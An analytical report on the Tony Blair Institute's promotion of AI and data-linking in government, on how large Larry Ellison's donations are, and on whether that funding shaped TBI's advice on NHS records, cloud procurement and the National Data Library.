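# The Tony Blair Institute's advocacy for AI and the dispute over Larry Ellison's funding

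## The institute, Larry Ellison's money and the dispute

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit company that publishes policy papers and advises governments. Tony Blair, British prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded it in 2016. It urges governments to adopt artificial intelligence, link the data they hold, give citizens a digital identity and rebuild public services on that basis, a programme it calls the Reimagined State. Its largest known donor is the personal foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases, cloud computing and health-record systems to governments. A government that took TBI's advice would probably buy more of the kinds of products Oracle sells. Journalists, former employees and some politicians argue that Ellison's money has skewed the advice towards Oracle's interests, which TBI denies.

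### A think tank and a consultancy

TBI's policy staff write papers and run events, many of them aimed at British ministers. Its advisers, some of them embedded in governments abroad, help leaders set priorities and carry them out. At the end of 2024 it had a presence in more than 40 countries, and it described over 90 per cent of its 122 active projects as technology-driven, according to its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025). Blair, the executive chairman, draws no salary and gives TBI most of his working time. TBI is a company with members instead of shareholders, and Blair is the only member, which in effect makes him its owner.

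The institute is enormous by the standards of British think tanks, with a turnover of $145.3m (about £117m) in 2023. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reports that two well-known rivals, Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, had incomes of £4.3m in 2023-24. The comparison slightly overstates TBI's size as a think tank, since its turnover also pays for a consultancy that works across several continents. Top pay has risen from $400,000 for the best-paid director in 2018 to $1.26m for the top earner in 2023.

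Estimates of TBI's staff numbers differ. TBI's own average for 2024 was 786. Geoghegan and Bulman reported more than 900 in September 2025, and a longer version of their investigation, Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, gives close to 1,000. A year later, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) reported over 700 in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*. A yearly average can differ from a count on one day, and TBI laid off dozens of people towards the end of 2025.

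Those layoffs followed two years of losses. Turnover grew to $161.3m in 2024, but costs grew too. Staff costs rose 24 per cent, according to *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, an American website about advocacy groups. TBI had aimed roughly to break even but recorded a deficit of $1.2m before tax and $4.3m after tax and currency adjustments. It ended the year with reserves of $33.1m. In late September 2026, Amin and Geoghegan were still citing the 2024 accounts as the latest.

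### Ellison and Oracle

Ellison was 81 when the 2025 investigation appeared, and a jump in Oracle's share price had just briefly made him the richest man in the world. By June 2026 he was sixth, with $202bn, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in *For Larry Ellison, Buying Trump Is the Bargain of the Century* (Heer, 2026). He also gives to politics directly. Lake (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says Ellison gave about $45m to a nonprofit that backed Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. He has given or promised TBI nearly eight times that amount.

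Oracle earned £1.1bn from the British public sector between the start of 2022 and the autumn of 2025, according to an estimate by the procurement analysts Tussell that Geoghegan and Bulman report. Ellison and Blair have known each other since at least 2003, when they posed together in Downing Street to mark a gift of supplies to 40 specialist schools. In 2024 they holidayed together off Sardinia.

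The grants come from the Larry Ellison Foundation, which is legally separate from Oracle, and Oracle's board has no control over them. It is doubtful how much this separation matters, because Ellison controls the grants and made his fortune from Oracle. Granted AI's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, an entry in a database of grant-makers, lists him as the foundation's president and sole director.

Ellison's support has also reached TBI through other bodies. TBI's *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2022* (2023) record that it ran a health-security partnership that year with Oxford scientists and the Ellison Institute for Transformative Medicine.

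### How much, and when

Geoghegan and Bulman put Ellison's support since 2021 at no less than £257m, a total that includes both money paid and money pledged. Agência Pública, a Brazilian investigative newsroom, lists the two separately, with $130m paid between 2021 and 2023 and $218m pledged since. These add up to $348m, or £257m at about $1.35 to the pound, roughly the rate in September 2025.

The yearly amounts are harder to establish. Kiran Stacey reported in the Guardian in April 2025, in *Blair's net zero intervention invites scrutiny of his institute's donors*, that the foundation gave more than £52m in 2023 and pledged a further £163m. The £163m looks like the same $218m converted to sterling. The £52m may be a dollar amount mislabelled as pounds, because Kindora's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, an online profile of the foundation's giving, lists three grants to TBI, of $44,000,000,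 $52,455,000 and $69,962,501.

Kindora dates the three grants 2023, 2024 and 2025, but each date is probably a year late, perhaps because it marks when the foundation filed its tax return. ProPublica's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, which is drawn from the returns, shows that the foundation spent $76.4m in 2024, which fits the $70m grant much better than the $52m one. If the dates are a year late, the grants line up with TBI's turnover as follows.

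| Year (probable) | Grant to TBI | TBI turnover | Grant as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $44.0m | about $122m | 36% |
| 2023 | $52.5m | $145.3m | 36% |
| 2024 | $70.0m | $161.3m | 43% |

If the Guardian was right to give the 2023 figure in pounds, the share for that year is higher. At the year's average rate of about $1.24 to the pound, £52m is $64.5m, or 44 per cent of turnover. So Ellison's grants were equal to between a third and a half of TBI's turnover. These ratios are approximate because they compare two organisations' accounts, and TBI may have recorded a gift in a different year from the one in which the foundation paid it, or spread it over several. Some money may also have reached TBI indirectly. Impala's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, another grant listing, shows $25m going to the Tony Blair Foundation, a sister charity in the United States.

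TBI grew quickly after the gifts began. In 2022 its turnover rose by $40m, or 49 per cent, and its average headcount rose from 337 to 514. Turnover nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024. TBI offered technology-related support to 84 per cent of the countries it worked with in 2022, up from 20 per cent in 2020. It attributes both the growth and the shift towards technology to demand from governments. The Covid-19 pandemic also gave governments their own reasons to want digital health systems during this period, so the timing is consistent with the critics' account but does not prove it.

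In 2025 TBI set up an "AI Incubator" to build software that it hopes to sell to governments. In *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva quote unnamed sources who said Ellison was going to fund the incubator but decided against it. The sources said TBI went ahead with money from elsewhere in the organisation. TBI declined to comment on the story.

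### Other income and the Global Network for Change

Governments pay TBI for some of its advice, as Azerbaijan did in 2024, when it hosted the COP29 climate conference. In 2018 TBI also confirmed donations from Saudi Arabia and the US State Department. Other foundations contribute too. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation was TBI's partner in a programme to deliver vaccines in Africa, and Granted AI lists a $1.5m grant for public-health work from the Anne Wojcicki Foundation to the American sister charity in 2022.

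Companies can also pay TBI through a membership scheme called the Global Network for Change. TBI had never published the scheme's members or prices, but Amin and Geoghegan obtained internal documents that put associate membership at $25,000 a year, with higher, undisclosed fees for higher tiers. The Financial Times reported the same entry price. Members include Amazon, AstraZeneca, BP, Coinbase, Microsoft, Octopus Energy and Uber. TBI offers them networking at events such as party conferences and "a more active role in selected policy programmes".

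The documents came out days before Labour's 2026 conference, where TBI had planned 21 events with about 14 ministers. The president of ServiceNow, a cloud software company that has defence contracts and belongs to the network, was due to introduce a conversation with the defence secretary at one event. TBI disclosed in its programme that companies "supported" such events but not that they belonged to the network. Sue Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, said this "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme". A former employee recalled a colleague's warning never to let it seem that companies were paying for access.

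TBI replied that it had done nothing improper or against the rules and that it does not lobby for members. It said it is no different from any other organisation that takes sponsorship to cover the cost of events, and that it has "a rigorous independence policy" for members and sponsors. The reply, as Amin and Geoghegan quote it, does not include the policy's terms, and TBI did not answer their question about how much the network earns.

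Within the week, *Tony's minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported a further claim, from an unnamed source, that at least one company had paid £500,000 to join. "We were charging whatever we could get away with charging," the source said. TBI refused to answer, called its questioner "clearly driven by a partisan anti-TBI agenda" and ended the correspondence. Unlike the $25,000 figure, which comes from documents, the £500,000 figure rests on this one source.

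Technology companies also sponsor TBI's events, including some that compete with Oracle for government work. Bright (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute Brings Gas-Guzzling Tech Giants to Labour Conference*, found that Google DeepMind sponsored two of TBI's events at the conference and OpenAI sponsored a conversation with the AI minister. None of this comes close to Ellison's money. TBI would need about 2,800 associate members to match his foundation's grant for 2024. But the sponsorships complicate the idea that TBI answers to a single company, since a good part of the technology industry pays for a place at its events.

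After the press coverage of autumn 2025, the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, who enforces Britain's lobbying law, asked TBI about its meeting with the investment minister on 29 January that year. The office's *Summary of investigation* (2025) cleared TBI of unregistered consultant lobbying in that matter. The legal test covers only a firm or person who communicates with a minister or a department's most senior official on behalf of a paying client, and TBI assured the registrar that nobody at the meeting was a paying client. The test does not cover a donor who funds an organisation that then argues its own case to ministers, so the ruling does not settle the dispute over Ellison's funding.

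### The 2025 investigation

Most of the detailed allegations come from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, two investigative newsrooms. Their reporters spoke to 29 current and former TBI staff and drew on public records and documents that British departments had released under freedom of information law. The New Statesman published the result on 24 September 2025, and Democracy for Sale ran its own version, *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin. The reporters describe an institute that was close to the British government, was so entangled with Oracle that the two held joint retreats, and was willing to do what some staff called "tech sales" abroad. They state that there is no suggestion of illegality.

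The Big Tech Invisible Hand coalition supported the reporting. It was led by Agência Pública and the Centro Latinoamericano de Investigación Periodística, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism. The coalition's name suggests that it was already critical of large technology companies, but that is no reason to discount the documents, because their contents do not depend on who paid to obtain them.

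The interviews need more care because most of the 29 people spoke anonymously, so a reader cannot check what job each person held, when they held it, or how they left. The reporters do not explain how they found them, and people with a grievance are generally more willing to talk about a former employer. Some had left because of Ellison's influence. But 29 is a large number for an investigation of this kind, a few still worked at TBI, and at least one, the former data analyst Marvin Akuagwuagwu, gave his name. More than a dozen had worked on advice to governments, across nine countries. Their testimony is decent evidence that many people inside TBI felt pressure to promote technology, especially Oracle's, but weaker evidence of how common that pressure was or who wanted it.

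The published versions also differ in tone. The New Statesman quotes a former senior adviser as saying that on tech policy "Oracle and TBI are inseparable". Agência Pública prints a longer form of the quotation, in which the adviser also accuses TBI of acting as a sales force, describing its role as going to developing economies to "sell them Larry Ellison's gear".

### What TBI denies

TBI responds that it and Oracle are "two separate entities" that collaborate to support some of the world's poorest countries, and says it is proud of that work. It says it does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology provider, and that it works with Oracle and others because it believes in technology. It also says that governments alone choose their suppliers and that it takes no part in its clients' procurement. It has insisted that Ellison is one of many major funders.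 Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, told reporters that there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced", meaning that TBI may spend them only on stated purposes.

TBI does have many funders, but that does not answer the objection that one of them gives so much. The ringfencing argument is better, and the American records lend it some support. GrantExec's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* lists the $44m grant as funding for "effective governance work in Africa". If the restriction holds, Ellison's foundation did not directly pay for TBI's papers on British data. It may still have helped indirectly, because a grant for Africa can free other income for London if TBI would otherwise have paid for the African work itself. The restriction also does not prevent the money from influencing TBI's work in Africa, where former staff say they had to push Oracle's products.

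Whether the denials rebut the criticism depends on what kind of influence the critics mean. A hypothetical comparison is a health institute whose main donor owns a soft-drinks company.

- **Instruction** means that the donor asks for a position and gets it. The owner rings the director and asks for the sugar tax to come out of a paper on obesity, and the director takes it out.
- **Anticipation** needs no phone call. The researcher knows who pays the bills, expects trouble over a sugar tax and writes about exercise.
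- **Amplification** leaves everyone's opinions alone. The director opposed sugar taxes years before meeting the donor, whose money now pays for twenty more researchers and a conference full of ministers.

TBI's denials mostly address the charge that Ellison gets what he asks for. The institute says it does not advocate for Oracle, has no role in procurement and has no conflict of interest, and the reporters have published no document in which Ellison asks for anything. The possibility that staff anticipate his wishes is much harder to deny, because a spokesperson cannot vouch for what a junior analyst decided to leave out. Even if TBI stays out of procurement, advice to pool a country's records in the cloud can favour the few firms able to do it, without naming them.

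TBI hardly disputes that Ellison's money amplifies its views. It says it works with Oracle because "we believe technology holds the key to the future", which is a claim to sincerity, and money can only amplify a belief that is sincerely held. People close to Blair told Geoghegan and Bulman that his conviction about AI is real. If the sources are right about the incubator, TBI pressed on with it after Ellison had said no, which also suggests sincerity. Still, a sincere belief backed by $70m a year will reach more ministers than an equally sincere one at a think tank with £4.3m.

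## The case for AI in government and its route to ministers

TBI made its main case to British ministers in papers published around the general election of July 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024) came out in May. TBI wrote it with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems and has sold them to the NHS. The fiscal side followed in July, in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*. Put together, the argument runs like this:

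1. Public services depend on labour, so their costs keep rising while their productivity stays flat. Governments respond by holding down pay and delaying investment, staff leave, and backlogs grow. TBI calls this the "doom loop".
2. Britain cannot comfortably tax its way out. Taxes would have to rise by 4.5 per cent of GDP by 2040 just to stabilise the national debt, with no improvement in services.
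3. Conventional reforms, such as looser planning rules, would add at most half a percentage point to annual growth over a decade.
4. AI can already speed up much of what public servants do, and it will improve.
5. Departments will not adopt it quickly by themselves, because their data sits in incompatible systems and officials are punished for projects that fail. The prime minister therefore needs an "AI Mission Control" in Downing Street, with linked data, more computing power and better pay for specialists.

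The first three premises are fairly ordinary British economic commentary. The argument is weakest where TBI goes from saying AI would help a great deal to calling it "the only solution". TBI expects four public-sector uses of AI (saving staff time, preventing illness, digital identity and better teaching) to save a little over £40bn a year by 2040. That is 1.5 per cent of GDP, or a third of the tax rise in the second premise. Growth in the wider economy contributes much more. In a scenario TBI calls "plausible albeit rapid", AI brings in up to £100bn a year of extra tax by 2040, enough to cover the whole gap. TBI concedes that the timing of this growth is highly uncertain, and rebuilding the civil service around AI would affect growth only indirectly.

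Blair has since made the case more strongly. In *The Labour Party Is Playing With Fire Over Its Future* (2026), he wrote that AI "will change everything" and that there is no point in debating whether that is good or bad. He wants all of government reorganised around AI, which City AM's *Tony Blair has issued a call to arms* noted with approval. In September 2026 TBI called for more AI in intelligence work. That idea also goes back to the May 2024 paper, which proposed "CrownIntel", a language model for national security that would cost up to £50m to build.

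The May 2024 paper lists Oracle first among four cloud companies from which the government should seek good rates, ahead of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The order is odd, since Oracle has the smallest cloud business of the four. But TBI asks for more competition between them and would let departments choose. It also wants suppliers of electronic patient records, including Oracle, to give outside systems a documented way to reach their data, a request it would probably have left out if it had written the paper to please Oracle.

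Faculty's interest is clearer, because the paper presents the company's NHS forecasting system as a success and predicts that government will need thousands of small AI tools, most of them built with outside help. Other companies also liked the plan. In a paper addressed to the next government, Microsoft proposed a delivery unit that built on TBI's Mission Control.

### The workforce estimate

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), published five days after the election, put a monetary figure on the fourth premise. TBI started from O*NET, an American database that breaks nearly 1,000 occupations into 19,281 tasks. It asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to classify each task by features that affect whether AI could do it. It fed those answers back to GPT-4 and asked it to judge whether AI could do the task. It then asked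 what kind of tool would be needed, how much time the tool would save and whether it would be worth the cost. TBI combined the answers with survey data on British workers.

TBI estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. It then excluded 2.3 million people in short-staffed professions, such as nurses and science teachers, because it assumed they would do less unpaid overtime instead of losing their jobs. That lowered the usable saving to a sixth, which TBI valued at £41bn a year, based on a public-sector wage bill of £240bn. Subtracting running costs of about £4bn leaves £37bn.

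The savings are much smaller in the early years. Costs average £4bn a year over the first parliament, and the cumulative net saving after five years is £15bn, so each pound spent returns about £1.80. The full £37bn depends on the government cutting its workforce by around a million people. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, put the job losses at about 1.15 million. A government could instead keep the staff and use their time to improve services, but it would then not save the money.

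TBI's other 2024 figures look similar and measure different things.

| Paper | Annual saving | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Governing in the Age of AI* | £40bn, averaged over five years | The value of time saved if AI takes on about a third of government tasks, a share taken from a civil service analysis |
| *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* | £37bn in the long run | A smaller wage bill, less the cost of AI |
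| *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* | £34bn by the end of the next parliament | The same workforce savings, before the rollout is complete |
| *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* | £37bn by the end of the next parliament | Workforce savings plus health, digital identity and education |

The £40bn is also slightly too high by the paper's own figures. TBI describes it as the gain after costs, but it is the gross gain of £199.7bn divided by five. Subtracting the paper's £9.2bn of costs first gives about £38bn a year.

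The workforce paper attracted ridicule within days. 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* reported that TBI had used GPT-4 after deciding that expert judgements on every task would be impractical. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the site that TBI might as well have shaken a Magic 8 Ball. She objected that asking a language model the same thing in two ways adds no evidence about the world.

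TBI replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results", according to PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024). It said it had "trained" the model with a set of rules, which it refined on about 200 tasks by comparing the model's answers with expert assessments and published experiments. Training normally means changing a model's internal parameters, whereas TBI describes writing better instructions. The comparison with experts does answer Bender, because it brings in outside evidence, but it covered about 1 per cent of the tasks.

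The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* also checks its figures against an experiment on office work. It reports time savings of 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project managers, close to what the experiment found. Both are desk jobs built around writing and analysis, where one would expect a language model to do well, so the match is little evidence that the paper's figures are right for police officers or care workers.

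In *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, Dallas Card complained that TBI had not published enough detail for anyone to repeat the work, but he doubted that human experts would have done much better. It is also unclear what a percentage of time saved would mean for an O*NET task such as compiling and analysing data on a site's drainage and layout. Some kind of AI probably already helps with that task, and better AI would change the job rather than simply take it over.

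Later evidence supports the general idea more than the number. A 2025 study by the Alan Turing Institute and government partners used a survey of how public servants spend their time and found that generative AI could support about 41 per cent of it (Werner, 2025, *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*). Supporting a task can mean saving very little time on it. When the government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, they reported saving 26 minutes a day on average, around 6 per cent of a working day. AI has improved greatly since GPT-4, so TBI may well have underestimated what it can do.

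Even if the true time saving were half of GPT-4's estimate and running costs stayed the same, the government would still come out about £16bn a year ahead. Turning saved time into money is harder. If six workers each save a sixth of their week, the government saves a salary only if a manager can reorganise their work so that five people can do it, and GPT-4's assessments of individual tasks do not help with that reorganisation.

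The estimate favours the AI industry in general. Oracle would get some of the spending on data systems and computing, but nothing in the method favours its products.

### Relying on foreign suppliers

A government that accepts this case will mostly be buying from American companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that full self-sufficiency is too expensive and too slow, and impossible for most countries. The United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent. The paper advises governments to control the parts of the technology that are too critical to outsource, steer those they can influence through regulation and purchasing, and depend on foreign suppliers for the rest.

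TBI attaches conditions to that dependence. It wants long-term agreements with stable prices, audit rights and a promise that the supplier will not cut off service. It says governments should keep enough computing power at home to run essential services in an emergency. Contracts should let them move data and models to another provider, and regulators should guarantee a right to switch. TBI warns that governments with long contracts covering critical data risk vendor lock-in, where they depend on one supplier because leaving would cost too much.

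This is sensible advice, and other institutions say something similar. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, recommends "managed interdependence", with several suppliers and systems that can move between them. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a brief from Cambridge University's ai@cam, is more pessimistic, warning that Britain's investment strategy risks producing managed dependence when the country needs lasting capacity of its own. The disagreement is largely about bargaining power. A right to switch suppliers is much less useful if every realistic alternative is also American, and TBI admits that steering can become "symbolic" when a state cannot enforce its rules.

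Oracle and its American rivals would gain from the advice to buy abroad. The advice on switching suppliers could hurt Oracle where it already holds a government's data and help it where a competitor does. TBI also criticises companies that sell "sovereignty as a service", local versions of global products that can deepen dependence. Oracle itself sells a sovereign cloud. The paper's acknowledgements include staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, who gave advice, but nobody from Oracle.

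### Regulation, safety and copyright

In June 2023 Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published a TBI paper on AI and Britain that took safety fairly seriously. They proposed a national laboratory, "Sentinel", to research and test advanced systems. They also wanted Britain to diverge from the European Union's AI rules in the near term. In its sovereignty paper, TBI still favours divergence, preferring separate rules for each sector to a single AI law. Blair goes further in his 2026 essay, arguing that Britain could not fully rejoin the EU if European policy keeps weighing regulation against the technology sector.

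The main objection to regulating by sector is that general-purpose models don't belong to any one sector. A health regulator can check a diagnostic tool, but it has little power over the company that trained the underlying model. Light regulation benefits AI developers most, but it also benefits Oracle because it rents computing power to them, including to OpenAI. The proposed Sentinel laboratory favours neither, since testing advanced models mainly creates work for the companies that build them.

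TBI's copyright paper of April 2025 caused more anger. It backed an exception that would let AI companies train on published work unless the owner opts out. TBI argued that developers would otherwise train their models in countries with looser rules, leaving British creators no better off. Musicians and writers objected that an opt-out makes them monitor how their work is used, and that copies already circulating online are almost impossible to withdraw. The position clearly favours AI developers over the creative industries, though Oracle's benefit is again indirect.

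### How the ideas reached ministers

TBI had support among ministers. Five days after the 2024 election, Blair told his institute's annual conference that there was "only one game changer", technology. Clarke (2024), writing for Politico, described a close group of Blairite ministers carrying his AI agenda forward. The following June, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, discussed AI in government on stage with Blair at a London festival and promoted the results of the Copilot trial, according to Microsoft.

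TBI's ideas also reached the government through people. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the government's main AI strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was published in January 2025. Tom Westgarth worked on it while TBI paid him. He had also co-written TBI's own plan for AI in government, which one bibliography lists as Iosad, Railton and Westgarth (2024). The two plans have a good deal in common.

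| TBI, May 2024 | Government |
|---|---|
| Merge the central digital and AI teams into a Mission Control in Downing Street | Merged the teams in July 2024, but in the technology department |
| Expand the national AI research computing facility to 30,000 specialist chips as fast as possible | Action Plan: expand its capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 |
| Give every public body a senior leader responsible for finding uses for AI | Action Plan: appoint an AI lead for each of the government's "missions" |
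| Create a tiered procurement process that tolerates riskier pilots | Action Plan: fund small pilots quickly and add controls as spending grows |
| Build a national security model and a legal adviser for officials | Action Plan: create a unit to back British AI companies and work with them |

The resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence. Clifford was enthusiastic about AI long before he wrote the plan, and almost everyone in British technology policy wanted more computing power and easier procurement. The digital teams were merged before the plan existed, and ministers did not put the merged team where TBI wanted. Westgarth's role is stronger evidence that TBI influenced the government, because it gave TBI a part in the drafting, but it does not directly show that Ellison influenced TBI. Ellison's money matters here mainly because it helps fund an institute of TBI's size, and a much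 smaller think tank would struggle to lend staff to a department.

Kirsty Innes worked on technology policy at TBI, then moved to Labour Together, a think tank close to the party leadership, where she co-wrote a 2025 proposal for a national digital identity. She later joined the technology department as a special adviser, a political appointee who works directly for a minister. Governments often recruit from sympathetic think tanks, and Innes may simply believe what she wrote. But TBI has much less persuading to do when a minister's adviser already shares its outlook.

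The Guardian reported that Blair also co-hosted a dinner for technology executives with Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who became a senior executive at Meta.

### What the transparency register leaves out

Most of these contacts would not appear in the transparency register, the published record of ministers' official meetings with outside people and organisations. The register covers meetings, so it does not record an outside employee's months of work on a government plan. It also generally leaves out conversations that special advisers and most civil servants have with think tanks. A dinner appears only if a minister attends officially and the department reports it. Ministers usually speak at party conferences as politicians, so those events are left out too.

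Even in a complete register entry, departments describe the purpose of a meeting in a few words and do not record who funds the visitor. TBI's entries therefore do not mention Ellison's gifts or the companies in the Global Network for Change.

In May 2026 Zack Polanski, the leader of the Green Party of England and Wales, asked in a letter for all the government's contacts with TBI to be disclosed. A disclosure that included Westgarth's work or an adviser's phone calls would have to go well beyond the register.

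On 27 November 2026 Democracy for Sale reported, in *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting*, that the government had removed a record of Blair's meeting with the Labour minister Shabana Mahmood. Counts of TBI's meetings based on the official record can therefore vary depending on when they are made. The removal does not prove concealment, since departments sometimes delete entries because they are wrong.

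## NHS records and the National Data Library

TBI's advice overlaps most with Oracle's business on public data, especially health records. The National Health Service (NHS) treats almost everyone in Britain from birth to death, and its records go back to 1948. With access to them, a researcher could follow a whole population for decades, find patients for a drug trial or train an AI model to predict disease. Geoghegan and Bulman cite an estimate that the records could be worth up to £10bn a year. Actual income is probably far lower. *A New National Purpose*, a TBI paper published in May 2024 by Kakkad, Mökander and colleagues, puts the NHS's income from commercial clinical trials at about £355m in 2018-19.

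Researchers struggle to use the records because thousands of NHS organisations each control part of them. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records and keep them mostly in software from two companies, EMIS and TPP, while hospitals buy their own systems. Two attempts to collect GP data nationally met public distrust. The government suspended the first, care.data, in 2016 after more than a million patients opted out, and it delayed a similar programme in 2021.

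Oracle could profit from linking all this data. A national service would need databases and cloud hosting, both of which Oracle sells, and Oracle has owned Cerner, a supplier of hospital record systems, since 2022. Oracle Cerner already runs One London, which joins up GP and hospital records for 9 million people. A national version would be worth much more, and the company that stored the data would be hard to replace. But rivals could win the work, and common standards for sharing records would make it easier for a hospital to leave Oracle.

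### TBI's two health papers of 2024

Kakkad and colleagues called for "two radical actions". The first was to create a single point of contact for researchers, the National Data Trust, which would find data, approve access and help recruit patients for trials. The second was to set it up outside the NHS, as a company in which the government and the NHS would hold about 70 per cent and industry investors the rest. They argued that NHS bodies plan for the short term, generally cannot carry money over between years and pay too little to attract data scientists.

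Under the plan, the trust "will not hold the actual data". The records would stay with the organisations that already control them, and only the access service would move. Geoghegan and Bulman wrongly describe this second action as hosting all the data outside the NHS. The difference matters for Oracle because managing access requires much less storage than keeping 60 million people's records. Kakkad and colleagues do not mention Oracle. Drug companies had the most to gain from their plan, since investors would get cheaper access where appropriate, though never exclusive access.

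Rory Collins, who runs UK Biobank, a research database of half a million volunteers, admired the aim but thought there was a simpler way. Scotland and Wales had already centralised much of their health data within the NHS, and he wanted England to do the same. He said NHS England had the systems and skills and lacked only secure long-term funding. His plan would have kept the work in the public sector but needed more central storage than TBI's.

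The Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing the NHS for the AI Era* followed in August 2024. TBI proposed a digital health record for every citizen within one parliament and set out four ways to build it. Some data would be stored centrally in the cloud, and the rest would stay where it was.

| Option | Main suppliers | TBI's case for it | TBI's case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | Open to bids | A design made for the purpose | High initial cost, likely delays, and old GP software stays in place |
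| Extend the Federated Data Platform | Palantir | The platform exists and could help with planning | No permanent data store, slow uptake, hard to bring in GP records |
| Extend GP systems | EMIS, TPP | Most people already have a GP record | A monopoly or duopoly, with vendor lock-in |
| Scale up local shared records | Graphnet, Patients Know Best, Oracle Cerner | About half of England already has most of the data in a local system | Many suppliers to coordinate, and regional differences |

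Geoghegan and Bulman give a misleading summary when they write that TBI found "good reasons" for building the new records with an existing system run by Oracle. TBI used those words about considering the fourth option as a whole. Oracle was the smallest of the three suppliers it named, behind Graphnet, whose platform covered 17 million patients, and Patients Know Best, which had 18 million records. TBI did say that the shared records in Manchester and London were probably the most advanced, and London's uses Oracle's system. But it recommended only that the health department evaluate the four options.

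The journalists are fairer about Palantir, an American data-analysis company. TBI never names Palantir but discusses at length the Federated Data Platform, the £330m system that the company runs for the NHS. As the journalists report, TBI blamed the platform's slow progress partly on opposition from privacy groups, and it called using the platform for direct patient care "a controversial option". It also worried about lock-in to a single supplier. On technical grounds, it objected that the platform fetches data when needed rather than storing it permanently, which would limit the training of AI models.

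That objection is the part of the paper most useful to Oracle, because database companies sell permanent central stores. TBI also thanked an Oracle employee for advice, along with more than 60 other people, including staff of Microsoft, Amazon and Patients Know Best. Nobody was listed as working for Palantir. But other proposals went against Oracle's interests. TBI now wanted a law to enforce its earlier request that suppliers of patient records open their systems. It also suggested buying the data store and the software on top of it from separate companies, which would weaken Oracle's hold on its customers.

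### Ellison in Dubai and the National Data Library paper

Blair interviewed Ellison at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2025. Ellison spoke by video link, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’* (2025). He wanted governments to gather their data on health, farming, infrastructure, procurement and borders. He wanted it in a single, secure database for AI models to use, and called this the "missing link", according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025). The NHS had "an incredible amount of population data", he said, but it was too "fragmented". The organisers' press release, the World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025), added that the data should sit in sovereign data centres. Ellison's company, Oracle, sells the kind of products he was recommending.

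Thirteen days later the Tony Blair Institute and a smaller British think tank, The Entrepreneurs Network, published *Building Britain's National Data Library*. They called the country's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose", a description that Geoghegan and Bulman present as echoing Ellison.

The shared word "fragmented" is weak evidence. Kakkad and colleagues had described NHS data that way nine months earlier. AstraZeneca's head, Pascal Soriot, also warned of "data fragmentation" at the same summit, according to Arab News' *Governments need centralized AI centers with accurate data for better public services* (2025). TBI must also have written most of a long joint report, with comments from more than a dozen outside experts, before Ellison spoke.

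TBI disagreed with him about the library's design. It wrote that the library "will not centralise data" and should not be "a giant data lake". Departments would keep their own records, and the library would link them when an approved user needed them, an arrangement known as a federated model. TBI allowed for linking some datasets in advance, because machine learning works less well on scattered data. It left health data out of the first phase because the law on patient confidentiality is so complicated. It did not mention Oracle, and Palantir appears only in the web addresses of two footnotes about past government contracts.

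Geoghegan and Bulman also point out that TBI proposed linking data from the NHS, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, HMRC, all Oracle customers. TBI suggested this as a way to find out which health problems keep people out of work. But Oracle has had hundreds of British government contracts, so almost any plan to link large departments would involve its customers.

In a 2022 video for Oracle, Blair had sounded closer to Ellison, praising a "shared vision to advance global health" through electronic records "stored in one place". Ellison had already begun donating to TBI. In its later papers, TBI was more cautious about central storage than Blair had been, which is hard to explain if Ellison was deciding its policy.

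### Meetings and emails

Charlotte Refsum, TBI's director of health policy, contributed to both the May 2024 paper and the National Data Library paper. Documents released under freedom of information law show that, less than two months after Labour won the 2024 election, the health department invited her to meet its head of digital policy, Felix Greaves. He asked for her help in designing a large public consultation on GP data and digital health ID. He was briefed to say that the department needed to "learn lessons" from past scandals over health data, which had hardened the public against sharing it with private companies.

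Refsum then joined an official working group on data and technology for the government's ten-year NHS plan. Ming Tang and Tim Ferris led the group, according to Digital Health's *Charlotte Refsum to sit on data and tech group*. Digital Health's *Members of data and tech group for 10 year health plan revealed* lists many other members, including people from the Alan Turing Institute, several hospital trusts, the trade body techUK and Understanding Patient Data, which works on public trust in health data.

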